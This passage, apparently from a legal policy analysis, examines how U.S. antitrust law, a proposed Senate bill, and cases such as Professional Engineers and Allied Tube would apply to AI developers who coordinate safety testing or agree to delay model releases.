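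The bill would protect companies that share information or assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit AI development or release if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't have to wait for approval.

A company that used this protection in a lawsuit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. "Exclusively" allows an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose. Suppose three developers agreed to delay new models for 60 days, and one of them was 50 days behind the others. The developer that was behind would have a commercial reason to welcome the delay, and might have trouble proving that safety was its only substantial purpose.

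The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a restraint if the companies couldn't prove their defense, or if the department showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall.

The U.S. Senate bill doesn't require openness, balance or appeals, so it would apply to SAFA's members even if the three founders held every vote. The SDOAA requires all five attributes but doesn't protect members. If Congress passed the Senate bill as written, SAFA's founders would have less legal reason to give outsiders votes.

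The text also excludes price fixing, boycotts and several other practices from the protection for sharing information, but doesn't repeat those exclusions for agreements to delay or limit AI. It doesn't restrict such agreements to the companies' own models either. Two cloud companies that refused to host a rival's untested model might argue that they were limiting its deployment for safety. They would still have to prove that purpose. Congress could rule out the argument by extending the boycott exclusion to these agreements.

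The public wouldn't see the notices, because the bill exempts them from disclosure. Secrecy is reasonable if a notice describes a weakness that attackers could use. But a startup might not learn why several developers had stopped offering it a model. The Justice Department could publish a short notice that leaves out the dangerous details.

Congress could also protect urgent cooperation without requiring the SDOAA's attributes, because engineers can't wait for a balanced committee before warning each other about an attack. It could still require those attributes before protecting lasting standards that are less urgent, such as a rule on which auditors may test frontier models.

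The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). A House version introduced the same day had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had also at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill.

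### Can safety justify less competition?

In *Professional Engineers* (1978), a code of ethics kept engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The engineers said competitive bidding would make their work dangerous. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Sherman Act assumes competition leads to better products and services as well as lower prices, so a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court left room for professional rules that promote competition.

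Developers who want to slow down together make an argument much like the engineers'. Thomas says competition has led OpenAI to spend less time on safety testing and Anthropic to give up a safety commitment that its rivals hadn't matched. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Even if the danger is real and serious, *Professional Engineers* is a major obstacle to an agreement that makes people safer only by reducing competition.

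A shared test is different because its safety benefit comes from giving buyers better information. A hospital can't easily find out for itself whether a model will reveal patient records when someone tricks it. If every developer uses the same test, the hospital can compare models, and developers can compete for a better score. This reasoning fits what the Court said about safety standards in *Allied Tube*.

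A minimum score for release is harder to defend, especially when the risk is a biological attack. The rule would mostly protect people who would never have bought the model, and it would do so by keeping cheaper models that hadn't passed from buyers who might prefer them. Heaters raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a fire can spread to the neighbors.

One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits of this kind against harm to competition, and warned that allowing such weighing would invite companies to justify restraints with many other social goals. Pitofsky's narrower reading of the case leaves more room to consider safety. A balanced committee can't resolve this disagreement. Its procedures may show that developers acted in good faith, but they don't make protecting strangers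 a benefit to competition.

SAFA would face less antitrust risk if it published tests and let each developer decide how to respond to the results. If its members believe that no company should release a model that fails the tests, the *Noerr* doctrine allows them to jointly ask Congress to require a passing score.
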